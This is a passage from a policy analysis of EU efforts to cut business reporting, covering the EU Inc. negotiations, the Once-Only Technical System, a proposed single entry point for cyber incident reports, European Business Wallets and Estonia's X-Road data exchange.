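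Several governments did not want the proposal to go beyond company law into tax, labour or insolvency. The Commission nevertheless included a simplified insolvency procedure for innovative start-ups and a common date for taxing employee stock options, while leaving the tax rates to member states. It says it does not intend to harmonise taxation. Since EU tax law requires the agreement of every government, the stock-option rule is an obvious target for objections.

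Most governments favoured abolishing the minimum capital for new companies or reducing it to a symbolic amount, but a few objected, and unions warned of empty shell companies. To address this, the Commission would let an EU Inc. pay money out to shareholders only if its assets still exceeded its debts and it could pay its bills for the next twelve months. This protects creditors of a working business but does little against a company that was empty from the start, which the initial check would have to catch.

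### The negotiation in December 2026

Ministers agreed on the Council's negotiating position on 23 October, according to the Council of the EU's *EU Inc* (2026). They kept online registration within two days for at most €100 but left out the central register, according to EconoTimes' *EU Council Negotiating Position Omits Proposed Central Register for EU Inc* (2026). Start-up advocates consider that register essential for making cross-border business easier.

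In the Commission's draft, the central register would come after the portal, and the budget assumes that it would start to replace the portal in 2030. Inês's filing would not depend on the central register, because her data would go from the Portuguese register to Portuguese authorities. Without the central register, though, founders would have no single place for the official records of every EU Inc. Its omission also suggests that governments would rather link their own registers than accept a central one. The Commission would have to take that into account if it designed "Only Once" around a shared database.

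The Parliament had supported the idea in a resolution on 20 January 2026, two months before the Commission published its text. It was nevertheless cautious about the chances of success (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The resolution called for strong protection of employees' participation rights, so the unions' objection is likely to return in the negotiations.

The EU institutions' joint roadmap for the single market, "One Europe, One Market", aimed for agreement on EU Inc. by the end of 2026. On 15 October the institutions recommitted to delivering it on time, according to the Council of the EU's *Steady progress on the 'One Europe, One Market' Roadmap* (2026). Ministers debated it again on 3 December, the Council reports. The Parliament and the Council do not appear to have announced a deal by then, which left them four weeks to meet the target.

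The European Commission's provisional timetable allows for adoption in 2026 or 2027, with the rules applying from 2028, so missing the target by a few months would not necessarily delay the first registrations.

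## The Once-Only Technical System: exchanging official documents across borders

EU Inc. is still a draft, but the EU has had a binding once-only law since 2018. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1724* (2018) created the Single Digital Gateway, which combines an information website with a duty on authorities to let people and companies from other member states deal with them online. Article 14 required the Commission and the member states to build the Once-Only Technical System (OOTS), a network through which an authority in one country can fetch official documents from an authority in another.

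### Which business procedures it covers

OOTS carries "evidence", meaning any document or data that an authority needs to confirm a fact or check that an applicant meets the requirements. For example, a company that notifies a foreign authority of its activity may have to prove that it is registered in its home country.

The regulation originally listed 21 types of procedure, and later laws added four. Ten of the 25 are for businesses, according to Interoperable Europe's *Once-Only Technical System, Single Digital Gateway and YourEurope in a nutshell* (2026), a page from the Commission's initiative for connecting public authorities' computer systems:

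- notifying an authority of a business activity
- registering as an employer with pension and insurance schemes
- registering employees with these schemes
- reporting the end of an employment contract
- paying social contributions
- submitting a corporate tax declaration
- registering as a data intermediary, which helps others share data
- registering as a "data altruism" organisation, which collects data that people donate
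- getting permits for critical raw materials projects
- getting permits for factories that make low-carbon technology

Article 14 (*Technical system for the cross-border automated exchange of evidence*) also covers procedures under four directives on professional qualifications, services and public procurement.

The law does not cover founding a company, its first entry in the business register, its later company-law filings, or insolvency and liquidation, according to a footnote in the European Commission's *First Implementation Report on the Single Digital Gateway* (2023). EU Inc. would handle many of these procedures through the linked business registers, so the two sets of rules overlap very little.

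VAT returns, statistical surveys and emissions reports are not on the list either. Tax declarations and social contributions are on it, but OOTS only fetches supporting documents for them, so the company still has to fill in the return.

The biggest limit is that Article 14 applies only between authorities in different member states. All four authorities that ask the metal-parts manufacturer for a headcount are in its own country, so OOTS would not save its bookkeeper any of that work. The system might help if the firm opened a workshop abroad and had to register there as an employer.

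### One exchange, step by step

In an example from the 2023 report, a small Italian business applying for a permit to operate in Germany has to prove professional qualifications it obtained in Italy and Austria.

The firm's representative starts on Your Europe, the EU's information website, and follows a link to the German authority's portal. She logs in with her Italian electronic identity. Germany can accept it under eIDAS, the EU law by which member states recognise each other's electronic identities. A connection point in each country passes the login across the border.

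The portal shows her which facts she has to prove, and she can ask it to fetch the proof. OOTS may start only after this explicit request, unless another law allows it to start without one. She can also upload the certificates herself.

The German portal now has to find out which Italian document meets the requirement. It consults the evidence broker, a shared list that matches a requirement in one country with the documents from another that prove it is met. It then looks up the issuing authority in the data service directory, which works as an address book. The Commission runs both services, but the documents travel directly from one country to the other.

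The request leaves Germany through an access point for eDelivery, a standard for sending messages securely between authorities' computers. An access point in Italy receives it, and Italian software retrieves the certificate from the register that holds it. The portal sends a separate request to Austria for the other certificate.

The representative sees a preview of the certificates before the German authority can use them. If one is out of date or belongs to somebody else, she can decline to send it. Once she approves them, they become part of her application.

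The German authority has to treat the certificates as authentic because they come from the offices that issued them. The European Commission presents this as protection against identities and documents faked with AI in *About OOTS*, its appeal to authorities to connect.

Another shared service, the semantic repository, stores agreed definitions and formats so that a German computer can find the date of issue in an Italian record. Many documents do not follow such a format. OOTS carries these too, as Interoperable Europe points out, but an official then has to read them, possibly in a foreign language.

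The broker and the directory depend on lists that national officials fill in and update. Ordinary software can do the lookup if the entries are correct.

An Austrian company completed such an exchange in June 2024. Its representative registered on the business portal of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German state, and the Austrian evidence arrived through OOTS. The exchange was part of a pilot that Austria, Germany and the Netherlands had been working towards since 2022, according to *Highest classification for the Austrian SDGR-Once-Only* (2024) by BRZ, the Austrian government's computing centre.

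### How it differs from "Only Once"

With OOTS, a company starts each exchange, knows which authority will receive the document and can check it first. Under Article 14, the receiving authority may also use the document only for the procedure in question. The German permit office could not pass the Italian firm's certificates on to the German tax office just because they might be useful there.

These limits protect the company and make it easier to comply with the data protection rule of purpose limitation. But they also prevent the sharing that "Only Once" seems to need, in which an authority uses a report that a company sent to someone else, probably without asking the company each time.

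The Commission could try to combine the two. Each authority's form might have a button that the company presses to let the authority collect an existing report from another office. The metal-parts firm would file its payroll once with the social insurance fund, then press the button on the tax office's form. It would keep control of its data and do less typing. But it would still have to visit every authority's website before every deadline, which many companies would not call reporting once.

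The button also would not solve the problem of definitions. A firm's correct headcount depends on which authority is asking, whereas a certificate proves the same fact to all of them. The evidence broker can match an Italian certificate with a German requirement, but it does not convert the document's contents. OOTS could deliver the tax office's headcount of 60 to the statistics office, but the statistics office would still need the figure under its own definition, which is 54.

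"Only Once" would also need a substitute for the preview. Under OOTS, the applicant can spot a wrong document before an official relies on it. If authorities exchanged reports in the background, a company might not learn of an error until it received a tax bill, especially if AI converted the figures along the way.

In the 2023 report, three years before the Taormina speech, the European Commission wrote that it was examining how OOTS could help small firms with "multiple reporting". The list of 25 procedures, which Interoperable Europe last updated in March 2026, does not include this use. "Only Once" could still reuse parts of OOTS, such as the access points and the address book, but it would need a new legal basis because Article 14 does not cover exchanges within one country.

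### What was running by 2026

Member states had until December 2023 to put all 21 original types of procedure fully online, including for users from abroad, and to connect to OOTS. Three months before the deadline, the Commission reported that a country's own nationals could complete 84% of the relevant procedures online, compared with 47% for users from other member states. This gap matters for OOTS because a company cannot request documents through a foreign portal it cannot use. The figures came from a 2022 survey, so access may have improved by the time the Commission reported them.

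The Commission's shared services went live in December 2023, but many of the national platforms they were supposed to connect were not ready. Croatia's platform began operating in 2025, according to the Croatian government's *National Once-Only Technical System (OOTS) for cross-border and national exchange of evidence*. That year Finland also launched a student finance service, one of the first in regular use.

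The Commission tracks countries' progress on a scale called the Acceleratormeter. Croatia reached the top level, 6, after a test event in June 2025. The government says in *OOTS platform* that services at this level are "ready to be rolled out". The scale therefore measures readiness, and a country can reach level 6 with hardly any users. Austria reached it in 2024 based on the pilot in North Rhine-Westphalia.

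The June 2025 test event was for both countries that were "(nearly) production-ready" and "those catching up", according to the European Commission's *The Once-Only Hub*. The event took place a year and a half after the deadline.

More precise numbers come from a Portuguese government update of May 2026, *OOTS in production in the European Union* (2026). It describes the system as operational in all 27 member states and gives these totals for the beginning of the year:

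- 255 administrative procedures
- 377 types of evidence
- 95 connected public authorities

If each country had listed just one national procedure for each of the 25 types, there would have been 675 procedures. The number of connected authorities was further from the target. The Commission estimated in 2022 that about 14,570 organisations would need to be able to request documents and 23,120 to provide them. Some do both, so the total is between 23,120 and 37,690, and the 95 connected authorities were at most 0.4% of it.

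In April 2026 the European Commission's web page advertised a much higher number, with the heading "+1,000 Public Authorities" above a sentence about "hundreds of public authorities connecting to the system". That figure may include authorities that were still preparing. Even 1,000 would be no more than about 4% of those that have to connect.

Both percentages could understate what users can do, because a country may link hundreds of local offices through one central platform. Connecting a single national company register is also more useful to businesses than connecting a hundred small town halls.

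Neither the Commission's page nor the Portuguese update gives the number of real exchanges. The authorities should be able to count them, because the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1463* (2022), which contains the system's technical rules, provides for a log of exchanges. The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, does not appear to have audited OOTS. It is therefore possible to say that the system works, but not how many companies have used it.

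The Commission's goal for 2026 was to connect every authority that the law covers. With 95 connected in January, it had little chance of doing so by the end of the year.

### What it costs and why it is late

The European Commission's *Assessment of costs of implementation of the once-only technical system* (2022) estimated that member states would spend about €400 million on connecting to the system and €112 million a year on maintenance. It warned that the cost could be from half to double the estimate. The figures exclude the cost of putting the procedures online. The Commission does not appear to have published what member states spent.

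Germany was expected to pay the most, €92 million, and Greece the least, €2.9 million. The gap has more to do with how the two countries organise their administration than with their size. In Germany, Italy and Spain, hundreds or thousands of local offices handle some of the procedures or issue some of the documents, and each has to join the system.

The staff calculated that a single national portal for all procedures would cost an average member state about €0.9 million. Adapting 1,000 existing portals would cost €86 million if they share the software behind them, and €199 million if each keeps its own.

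Connecting the offices that supply documents would also cost less in a country that already had a national network for exchanging data. Linking 1,000 data sources one by one would cost about €22.5 million, compared with €6.9 million if half of them were already on such a network. Twenty member states had one.

Local administration also caused delay because some governments did not know which of their offices the law covered. In 2022, four years after the regulation, the European Commission still complained of a "continued lack of clarity" about who was responsible for which procedures and documents.

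The Commission itself contributed to the delay. It adopted the technical rules in August 2022 and published them in September, which left member states 15 months to build and test their systems. Governments could start some work earlier, such as listing their procedures, but could not safely order software while the specification might still change.

Companies also had trouble logging in. An electronic identity usually proves who a person is, but a foreign portal also requires proof of which company that person may act for. Member states have to notify the Commission of the identity systems they want other countries to accept. In September 2023 the Commission was still urging them to do so, "in particular for legal persons" (companies and other organisations).

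In February 2026 the group that coordinates the system adopted version 2.0 of its technical design, which adds driving licences, short-term rentals and better support for structured data. The new version is not compatible with the old one, so national administrations that had already connected have to plan the change to keep their connections working.

The Commission responds that the Once-Only Technical System (OOTS) is "tested, proven, and ready for your authority" and reminds authorities that they are legally required to connect. Since 2023 it has organised three-day events at which national teams test their connections with one another. It has also made the software available for anyone to reuse. It wants to link OOTS to the European Digital Identity Wallet, an app for proving one's identity and storing documents, so that countries can use the same components for both.

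The Portuguese government agrees that the main challenge is now institutional. This is plausible, since the shared services have been running since 2023. But the incompatible update shows that technical work remains, and offices that waited for version 2.0 have avoided a conversion.

The system's timetable is a discouraging precedent for "Only Once". The EU adopted the regulation in October 2018, and a little over seven years later 95 authorities had connected to a system that only moves existing documents. If a law on "Only Once" took as long, companies would notice little change before the mid-2030s.

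### The savings: forecasts and evidence

A policy brief by Interoperable Europe (2025) contains two large forecasts. The Single Digital Gateway as a whole would save companies more than €11 billion a year, and the once-only principle would save about €5 billion a year. The Commission has also published much smaller figures, which rest on interviews or website statistics:

| Saving | What it covers | Where the number comes from |
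|---|---|---|
| More than €11 billion a year | Companies using the whole gateway | Forecast |
| About €5 billion a year | The once-only principle | Forecast |
| €5,247 per procedure | Small and medium-sized firms using OOTS | Interviews and a simulation |
| About €2.5 million a year | Readers of Your Europe's business pages | Time spent on the website in 2022 |

Only the last figure is based on what people did, and it does not concern document exchange. Visitors spent more than 120,000 hours on the business pages in 2022. The Commission valued this time at €23.90 an hour, Eurostat's figure for the average cost of legal advice. This assumes that each hour of reading replaced an hour with a lawyer, but some readers would never have hired one, and those who did would probably have paid more than €23.90 an hour.

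The European Commission's figures for the savings from OOTS are projections, but it presents them as existing results. On its page for authorities, it writes that businesses "save" an average of €5,247 per cross-border procedure and that OOTS "cuts" the time small firms need by 44%. According to Academic Jobs' *EU Once-Only Principle*, an article on a careers website, researchers interviewed 43 small firms and self-employed people in 18 countries in 2024 about how they had dealt with authorities abroad and what it had cost them. The researchers then simulated the same process with OOTS in full operation.

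In the simulation, the cost for small firms fell from €9,989 to €4,742, and the time fell from 14.4 weeks to 8. Self-employed people saved less money (€1,508) but a larger share of their time (53%).

Forty-three participants are enough to identify where problems occur, but too few for a reliable EU-wide average. Most of them had also opened a branch or subsidiary in another country. The regulation excludes the procedure for founding a subsidiary, so part of the simulated saving may come from steps that OOTS cannot perform.

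The same caution applies to the European Commission's claim that OOTS improved the experience of more than 91% of its users. In the Academic Jobs account, 91% of study participants agreed that OOTS would make expanding abroad substantially easier. If the Commission's figure comes from that study, the respondents were judging a demonstration.

Even if the estimated saving of €5,247 per procedure is right, the total depends on how much companies use the system. About 21,000 business procedures a year would save enough to match the expected maintenance cost of €112 million. To save €5 billion, companies would have to complete about 950,000 a year. OOTS also serves students, pensioners and people who move house, and their savings and those of the authorities would count too. But without a published number of exchanges, nobody outside the system can tell whether companies complete even 21,000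 procedures a year.

Another estimate casts doubt on the large forecasts. In its 2023 report, the European Commission cited a study that broke down the extra costs of companies that deal with authorities abroad:

- €30 million for gathering information, mostly through paid advice
- €22 million for submitting documents
- €11 million for certification
- €7 million for collecting data and documents

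OOTS could reduce the last three, which total €40 million. If these are yearly costs, as seems likely, removing all of them would save companies about a third of the system's maintenance cost.

The true benefit could be larger, because the Commission does not explain which procedures the study covered, and cheaper paperwork might persuade more firms to expand abroad. It would have to be more than a hundred times larger to reach €5 billion. One likely reason for the gap is that most companies seldom deal with a foreign authority but report to their own country's authorities all year. Sharing data between authorities within a country could therefore save companies far more than OOTS, but the 2018 regulation does not require any member state to do it.

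## One entry point for cyber incidents and a digital wallet for companies

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed two systems that companies could also use with authorities in their own country. The Once-Only Technical System (OOTS) does not cover these domestic exchanges. An organisation hit by a cyberattack would use the single-entry point to report it to several authorities at once. A company would use the European Business Wallet to prove its identity online and send signed documents to public offices.

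The entry point and the wallet were both part of a "digital package", which the European Commission explains in a set of questions and answers titled *Digital Package*. The entry point belongs to the digital omnibus, which amends EU laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity, while the wallet has its own draft regulation. The package also includes changes to the AI Act and a strategy for giving AI developers more data.

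### Reporting one data breach under three laws

Suppose a bank discovers at 9:00 on a Monday that attackers have copied the records of 40,000 people. The attack also takes the bank's app offline for five hours. The app runs on a cloud provider's servers.

Three EU laws require reports about this attack. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data. NIS2 is a directive on cybersecurity in important sectors such as energy, transport and cloud computing. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers the computer systems of banks, insurers and other financial firms.

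| Law | Who reports to whom | Which incidents | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The bank, to the data protection authority | Personal data breaches, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after discovery |
| NIS2 | The cloud provider, to the national incident response team or cybersecurity authority | "Significant" incidents, which cause or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller report within 72 hours, final report a month after that |
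| DORA | The bank, to its financial supervisor | "Major" incidents, which affect critical services and meet further criteria | First notice within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major and 24 hours of discovery, update 72 hours after the notice, final report a month after the update |

The bank does not have to file a NIS2 report because DORA replaces NIS2's reporting rules for financial firms. However, a member state may require banks to send their DORA reports to the cybersecurity authority as well.

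Under DORA, a malicious break-in counts as a major incident if it affects a critical service and could lead to data loss. Other incidents that affect critical services count as major only if they meet at least two thresholds, such as more than two hours of downtime or more than 100,000 affected clients.

If the bank classifies the attack as major at 13:00, it must notify its supervisor by 17:00 that day, possibly before it knows whose records are missing. The GDPR report is due on Thursday at 9:00 and the DORA update at 17:00. If the breach puts people at high risk, the bank must also inform them directly.

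### What a single submission would change

With the entry point, the bank would submit its information on one platform, which would pass the relevant parts to each authority, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting*. The law firm calls this "report once, share many". The bank would enter its name, the time of discovery and a description of the attack only once.

A company would still have to answer questions specific to each authority. The data protection authority needs to know what kinds of personal data the attackers took and how this could harm people. The financial supervisor asks about the outage, interrupted transactions and losses.

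The data protection authority and the supervisor even need different counts of the people affected by the attack. Suppose 10,000 of the 40,000 people are former customers, and the outage affected 120,000 current customers, including the other 30,000. The data protection authority needs to know about the 40,000, and the supervisor about the 120,000. A common form would need a separate field for each figure, as with the metal-parts manufacturer's headcounts.

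The bank would also have to return to the platform to file the later reports. The European Commission says the entry point will not change existing reporting obligations or which authorities receive the reports. The cloud provider would file separately because it is a different company with its own duties.

The Commission expects the entry point to halve the reporting effort for a large majority of organisations. The time spent on forms could plausibly fall by that much if a company currently gives two authorities mostly the same information. The total work is less likely to halve, because the company must still investigate the attack however many forms it fills in.

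Other parts of the omnibus would change the obligations themselves. The Council of the EU's *Presidency Note* (2026) describes a draft under which organisations would have to report a data breach under the GDPR only if it was likely to cause a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours to do so. The bank could then wait until Thursday afternoon and send the GDPR report together with the DORA update. But data protection authorities would no longer hear about many smaller breaches. This change would save work by abolishing some reports, whereas the entry point would keep them and remove some of the repetition.

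The entry point would also cover incidents under a directive on critical infrastructure and the EU's digital identity law, and it would later extend to some rules for energy and aviation. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry association, wants the entry point to include the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the association welcomes the entry point but writes that "simplification cannot stop at the portal". Most of the remaining work in the bank example comes from different deadlines and definitions, which supports this view.

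AI does not appear to have a role in the entry point. As with EU Inc., ordinary software can forward labelled fields. A bank might use a language model to turn its engineers' notes into a first draft, but it can already do that.

### The security objection

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would build and run the entry point, drawing on its experience with a similar platform for reports under the Cyber Resilience Act.

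In March 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden objected to the single entry point. Their informal position paper, *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026), warned that collecting sensitive reports from 27 countries in one place would make the EU more vulnerable to attack. Incident reports can describe weaknesses that a company has not yet fixed, so a hacker who broke into the platform could learn how to attack many companies. The governments also worried that companies across the EU would depend on one system, which might fail during a crisis.

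The Commission replies that neither it nor ENISA would have access to the reports unless the law in question gave it to them. It has also promised "robust security safeguards" (quoted in Mondaq, *The European Commission's digital package*). In February 2026 the Commission and ENISA added that companies would keep direct ties with national regulators and that member states would have a formal role in designing and overseeing the platform (Tar and Bertuzzi, *EU Commission sets out details for single-entry cyber incident reporting platform*, 2026).

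This only partly answers the objection, because barring ENISA's staff from reading reports does not stop a hacker who gets past the safeguards. The risk would be much smaller if the platform encrypted each report for its recipient and deleted it after delivery. But the platform has to read at least a report's labels to filter it, and companies that add information over several weeks will want to see what they sent before.

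The six governments had other reasons to prefer national systems. A national incident response team helps victims stop an attack as well as taking their reports, and small firms in particular may trust an office they know. Most organisations also operate in only one or a few countries, so they have little need for an EU-wide platform. This last argument is convincing for the bank, because its authorities are mostly in its home country.

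The governments proposed instead a public website where ENISA would explain who must report what and link to the national forms. The site would not store reports. The governments also wanted the EU to align deadlines, templates and definitions before building anything. The website would save companies some searching, but they would still have to fill in each form. Common definitions would help whether the portal was national or European.

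### The Council's switch to national entry points

The Council largely adopted the six governments' approach. By June, the Council's Cypriot presidency had replaced the EU entry point in its draft with an ENISA information site and a national entry point in each country. More than a dozen member states supported this, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*.

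The June draft let governments choose how to set up their entry points and required them only to "endeavour" to make these work with those of other countries. ENISA would develop optional open-source software for them. The Council of the EU noted that the lack of an impact assessment had made the omnibus harder to examine.

A group of countries led by Germany then asked for more time, and the Council took the omnibus off its agenda at the end of June, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). On 21 October, governments agreed on a position. It keeps the national entry points and the EU information site, and adds provisions on harmonising reports and on cross-border incidents (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026).

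For a bank in one country, a good national entry point could save as much work as an EU one, but a banking group with subsidiaries in three countries might have to learn three systems. How much extra work that means depends largely on whether governments agree on common forms, which the Council's position encourages.

Nine days after von der Leyen's speech in Taormina, governments rejected a central EU system for one narrow type of report. Like the omission of the central register from the Council's position on EU Inc., this decision is a warning for "Only Once". A central database for tax, payroll and environmental data would be a far more attractive target for hackers.

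Negotiations on the omnibus cannot start until the European Parliament adopts its own position. It had not done so when the Council agreed on its mandate, and does not appear to have done so by early December 2026. The EU-level entry point could still return, but only if the Parliament asked for it and persuaded the governments that had just removed it.

### What a business wallet holds

A European Business Wallet is software in which a company would keep its official identity data and its digital licences, permits and certificates as proof of who it is and what it may do. It would also record who may act for the company, for example that the bookkeeper may file tax returns but not sign contracts. This addresses a problem that slowed OOTS, in which foreign portals often could not identify the company a person represented.

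A company could use the wallet to sign and time-stamp documents. It would send them through a registered delivery service, which, like registered post, provides evidence of when a message was sent and received. A European directory would list the addresses of companies and authorities. Self-employed people could use the delivery service with the EU's personal identity wallet, without a separate business identity.

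### How an authority checks a signed document

Suppose the metal-parts manufacturer wants to open a second workshop, and the permit office there asks for its environmental certificate. The firm has the certificate in its wallet with an electronic seal, which is an organisation's equivalent of a signature. The wallets build on the eIDAS rules for electronic identity, under which such a check works roughly as follows:

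1. When the environmental regulator issues the certificate, its software calculates a hash, a short code that works as the document's fingerprint. It signs the hash with a secret key that only the regulator has. The result is the seal.
2. The firm sends the certificate and the seal to the permit office.
3. The office's software calculates the hash again from the document it received. With the regulator's public key, it checks whether the seal matches. If anyone has changed even one digit, the check fails.
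4. The software checks that the public key really belongs to the regulator. A company on an official list of trusted providers vouches for this, and the software confirms that it has not withdrawn its approval.
5. The office checks separately whether the person who sent the application may act for the firm.

A valid seal proves who issued the document and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the contents are correct. If the regulator made a mistake in the certificate, the seal would still be valid. If the firm sealed its own headcount, the office would know only that the firm vouched for the number.

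None of these steps needs AI, and the wallet proposal does not appear to give it a role. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), which introduces the wallets alongside the changes to digital law, describes them as tools for verifying identities and for signing, time-stamping and exchanging information. AI would be a poor substitute for the seal check, which gives an exact answer even when a forgery looks perfect.

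### Which public bodies would have to accept wallets

Under the Commission's proposal, companies could choose whether to use a wallet, but public bodies at all levels, including the EU's own institutions, would have to accept wallets within two years of the law's adoption. Bodies with compatible systems could keep using them for up to three years, according to NTT DATA's *European Business Wallet*.

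The Council of the EU weakened this duty in its *Proposal for a Regulation on the establishment of European Business Wallets* (2026), the text that governments prepared for their June meeting. Authorities could decide how to accept wallets and could keep their existing websites and tools. They could still require a document in a particular electronic form, as long as they did not reject wallets merely because they are digital. Each country would decide whether to fine public bodies that broke the rules, and the draft exempts public security and defence.

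These changes avoid the expense of replacing national systems that already work, but a company could have a wallet and still have to fill in each authority's form. The metal-parts manufacturer, for example, might need only one login instead of four but would still have to report four headcounts.

The Council's text mentions companies' right to submit information a single time, but only to state that the wallet law would not affect it. Under another clause, wallets should reuse parts of OOTS and the linked business registers where appropriate.

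With a wallet, a company could also reuse data by passing it from one authority to another. For example, the social insurance fund might issue a sealed statement of the firm's staff and working hours, which the firm could forward to the statistics office. The firm would keep control of its data but have to act each time, as it would when fetching reports through OOTS at the press of a button. The statistics office would also need to accept the statement in place of its own form.

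The office's software could work out the 54 full-time posts only if the statement listed working hours in labelled fields rather than being a scanned page. Eero Heinäluoma, the Finnish member who leads the Parliament's work on wallets, wanted to move from sharing documents to sharing this kind of structured data, according to Identity Week's *Rapporteurs report about the EU wallet business*.

### The estimate of €150 billion in savings

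In its questions and answers, the European Commission writes that businesses could save "up to €150 billion annually" if all companies take up wallets. This conflicts with its page *Business wallets*, which states that wallets should save businesses "at least" €160 billion a year.

NTT DATA, the IT company that led the cost-benefit study for the Commission, also gives a figure of at least €160 billion, plus €5 billion for public administrations. *Executive summary European Business Wallet Regulation 2025*, written by a wallet vendor, reports that the Commission's staff put the potential at €225 billion a year if digital processes replaced all manual ones and companies had fully adopted wallets.

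The €150 billion is also the Commission's estimate of all recurring administrative costs for businesses in 2022. If wallets saved that much on dealings with authorities alone, they would eliminate the entire cost of complying with reporting and similar duties, including the cost of calculating the numbers businesses report. Unless one of the two figures is badly wrong, a large part of the estimated savings must come from elsewhere, probably from dealings between companies, such as checking a new supplier or signing a contract.

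The Commission does not seem to expect the full €150 billion soon, because in November 2026 it counted only €22.3 billion for all its simplification proposals.

Universal uptake is an unrealistic assumption for a voluntary tool. Lower uptake would reduce savings between companies especially fast, because both sides need a wallet. If half of all companies had one and they dealt with each other at random, only a quarter of their transactions would involve two wallets. The table applies this simple model to the €150 billion:

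| Companies with a wallet | Savings if all come from dealings with authorities | Savings if all come from dealings between companies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | €150 billion | €150 billion |
| 50% | €75 billion | €37.5 billion |
| 20% | €30 billion | €6 billion |

Actual savings could be higher than the model's estimate because the firms with the most paperwork have the most reason to adopt wallets early. They could be lower if authorities use the freedom in the Council's text to keep their old procedures.

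The estimate depends just as much on the saving per task, meaning the cost of doing it by hand minus the cost of doing it with a wallet, which is then multiplied by the number of tasks. The EU has roughly 33 million businesses, so €150 billion comes to about €4,500 a year for each. At the €30 an hour used earlier for a clerk, the average business would have to save 150 hours a year, or about three hours a week. A large exporter could save far more, but most EU businesses are tiny, and many sole traders do not spend three hours a week on tasks a wallet could speed up.

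The comparison with manual processes is also a problem because many companies already file taxes and sign contracts online, and others will start doing so without a European wallet. A forecast of the law's own effect should exclude both groups' savings and subtract what companies pay for wallets and what authorities spend on connecting to them.

The €150 billion is best read as an upper limit on what digital paperwork might save companies under ideal conditions, rather than as a forecast. Even 2% of that would be €3 billion a year, so wallets could still be worth introducing.

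### The wallet negotiations in December 2026

The wallet proposal has advanced further than the omnibus. The Council adopted its position on 9 June 2026. Besides loosening the duties on public bodies, it set stricter conditions for companies that want to provide wallets and gave national supervisors up to 60 days to review their applications, twice as long as the Commission had proposed (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *European business wallets*, 2026).

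In September, members of the Parliament approved an amended version that takes more account of smaller businesses and aims to make the wallets affordable and easy to use, according to MLex's *European Business Wallets plan gets first Parliament approval* (2026). By the end of October, the Parliament and the Council were negotiating a final text, according to BILL's *Establishment of European Business Wallets*, an AI-generated legislative tracker.

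EU leaders asked for a deal by the end of 2026, but the negotiators do not appear to have announced one by early December. Even if they finished on time, the two-year deadline in the Commission's proposal would give public bodies until about the end of 2028 to accept wallets. The Council wants longer deadlines that depend on when the Commission finishes the technical rules. Late technical rules delayed OOTS, so many companies may not be able to use a wallet with every authority before the Commission's mandate ends in 2029.

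## Estonia and the Netherlands: two national systems for sharing business data

The EU systems described so far carry identities, certificates and incident reports, but they do little about the tax, payroll and statistical returns that companies file all year in their own country. Estonia and the Netherlands have worked on those returns for about two decades. Estonia began by letting authorities fetch data from one another, while the Netherlands began by getting authorities to agree on definitions.

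### Estonia's ban on duplicate databases

Estonia's Public Information Act forbids public bodies from setting up separate databases to collect the same data. The ban is in a chapter on databases that took effect in 2008. Since April 2019, the act has also required public databases to follow the "one-request-only principle", another name for the once-only principle.

The act gives each fact one official source, a database called a base register. For example, the business register records companies' addresses as part of its own duties, so its addresses count as "basic data". Any other state database that uses a company's address has to take it from the business register.

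Before an Estonian authority can open a database or change what it collects, it must have the technical documentation approved by the Information System Authority, the Data Protection Inspectorate and the national statistics office, Statistics Estonia. These bodies can therefore stop a duplicate question before any company has to answer it. But the ban on duplicate collection covers only "the same data", so an authority could still ask for figures under a different definition.

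### One query through X-Road

Estonian authorities must use X-Road, software that connects their separate systems, to exchange data with state databases. Each organisation connects through a security server, a computer between its own systems and everyone else's. Before two organisations exchange data, they must agree on which service one will offer the other.

Suppose a town's permit office wants to check who may sign for a company, which the business register knows. Under the rules in X-Road's *Use Case Model for Member Communication* (2015), the query works roughly like this:

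1. The office's system sends the company's registration number to the town's security server. The server checks that it knows this system and, under the strictest setting, that the system has the right certificate.
2. The server looks up the address of the register's security server in a list it has downloaded from a central server. The two security servers check each other's certificates and open an encrypted connection.
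3. The town's server signs the request with the town's secret key, saves the request and signature in its log, and sends them.
4. The register's server checks that the register has opened this service to the town's system. It then verifies the signature and logs the request.
5. The register's database supplies the names. Its server adds a hash of the request, the same kind of digital fingerprint that business wallets use, then signs the reply, logs it and sends it back.
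6. The town's server checks the signature and the hash, which proves that the reply belongs to this request. It logs the reply and passes it to the permit office.

The servers also time-stamp the logged messages, by default in one batch a minute, according to *How Is the Time-Stamping Service Used in X-Road*, a guide from NIIS, the institute that develops the software.

The data travel directly between the two organisations without passing through the central server. This avoids part of the security objection that six governments raised against the EU's entry point for cyber incidents, because a hacker would find no central store of reports, although the individual databases remain targets.

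X-Road grants access to organisations rather than individual officials, according to its website, so each organisation has to make sure that only the right staff send queries. The log can provide proof of misuse, but only if an administrator checks it. NIIS's *X-Road Logs Explained* says that only the organisation that runs the server can read its log, and that checking it always takes manual work.

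Estonia also has a data tracker that shows people which authorities have viewed their personal data. It covers only 22 databases because authorities join voluntarily. In November 2026 the government approved a bill that would extend it to about 300, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026). Liisa Pakosta, the minister for justice and digital affairs, said the tracker had already helped uncover several cases of misuse and a cyberattack.

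### What Estonian companies still file

Neither the ban nor X-Road has ended duplicate reporting. In November 2024, Estonian authorities required more than 400 reports with over 60,000 data fields, and companies often had to submit the same data again, according to The Baltic Times' *Estonia to reduce bureaucracy for businesses* (2024).

Kaido Paabusk, a deputy head of Statistics Estonia, told companies in January 2026 that his office would ideally send them no questionnaires. It sent questionnaires to about 25,000 companies in 2025. According to the slides from the event, Statistics Estonia's *Ettevõtete andmete esitamine 2026* (2026), the office still needs them because some data are not in any register and others are too unreliable to use. Some register data are also in the wrong unit, at the wrong level of detail or for the wrong period, which X-Road cannot fix.

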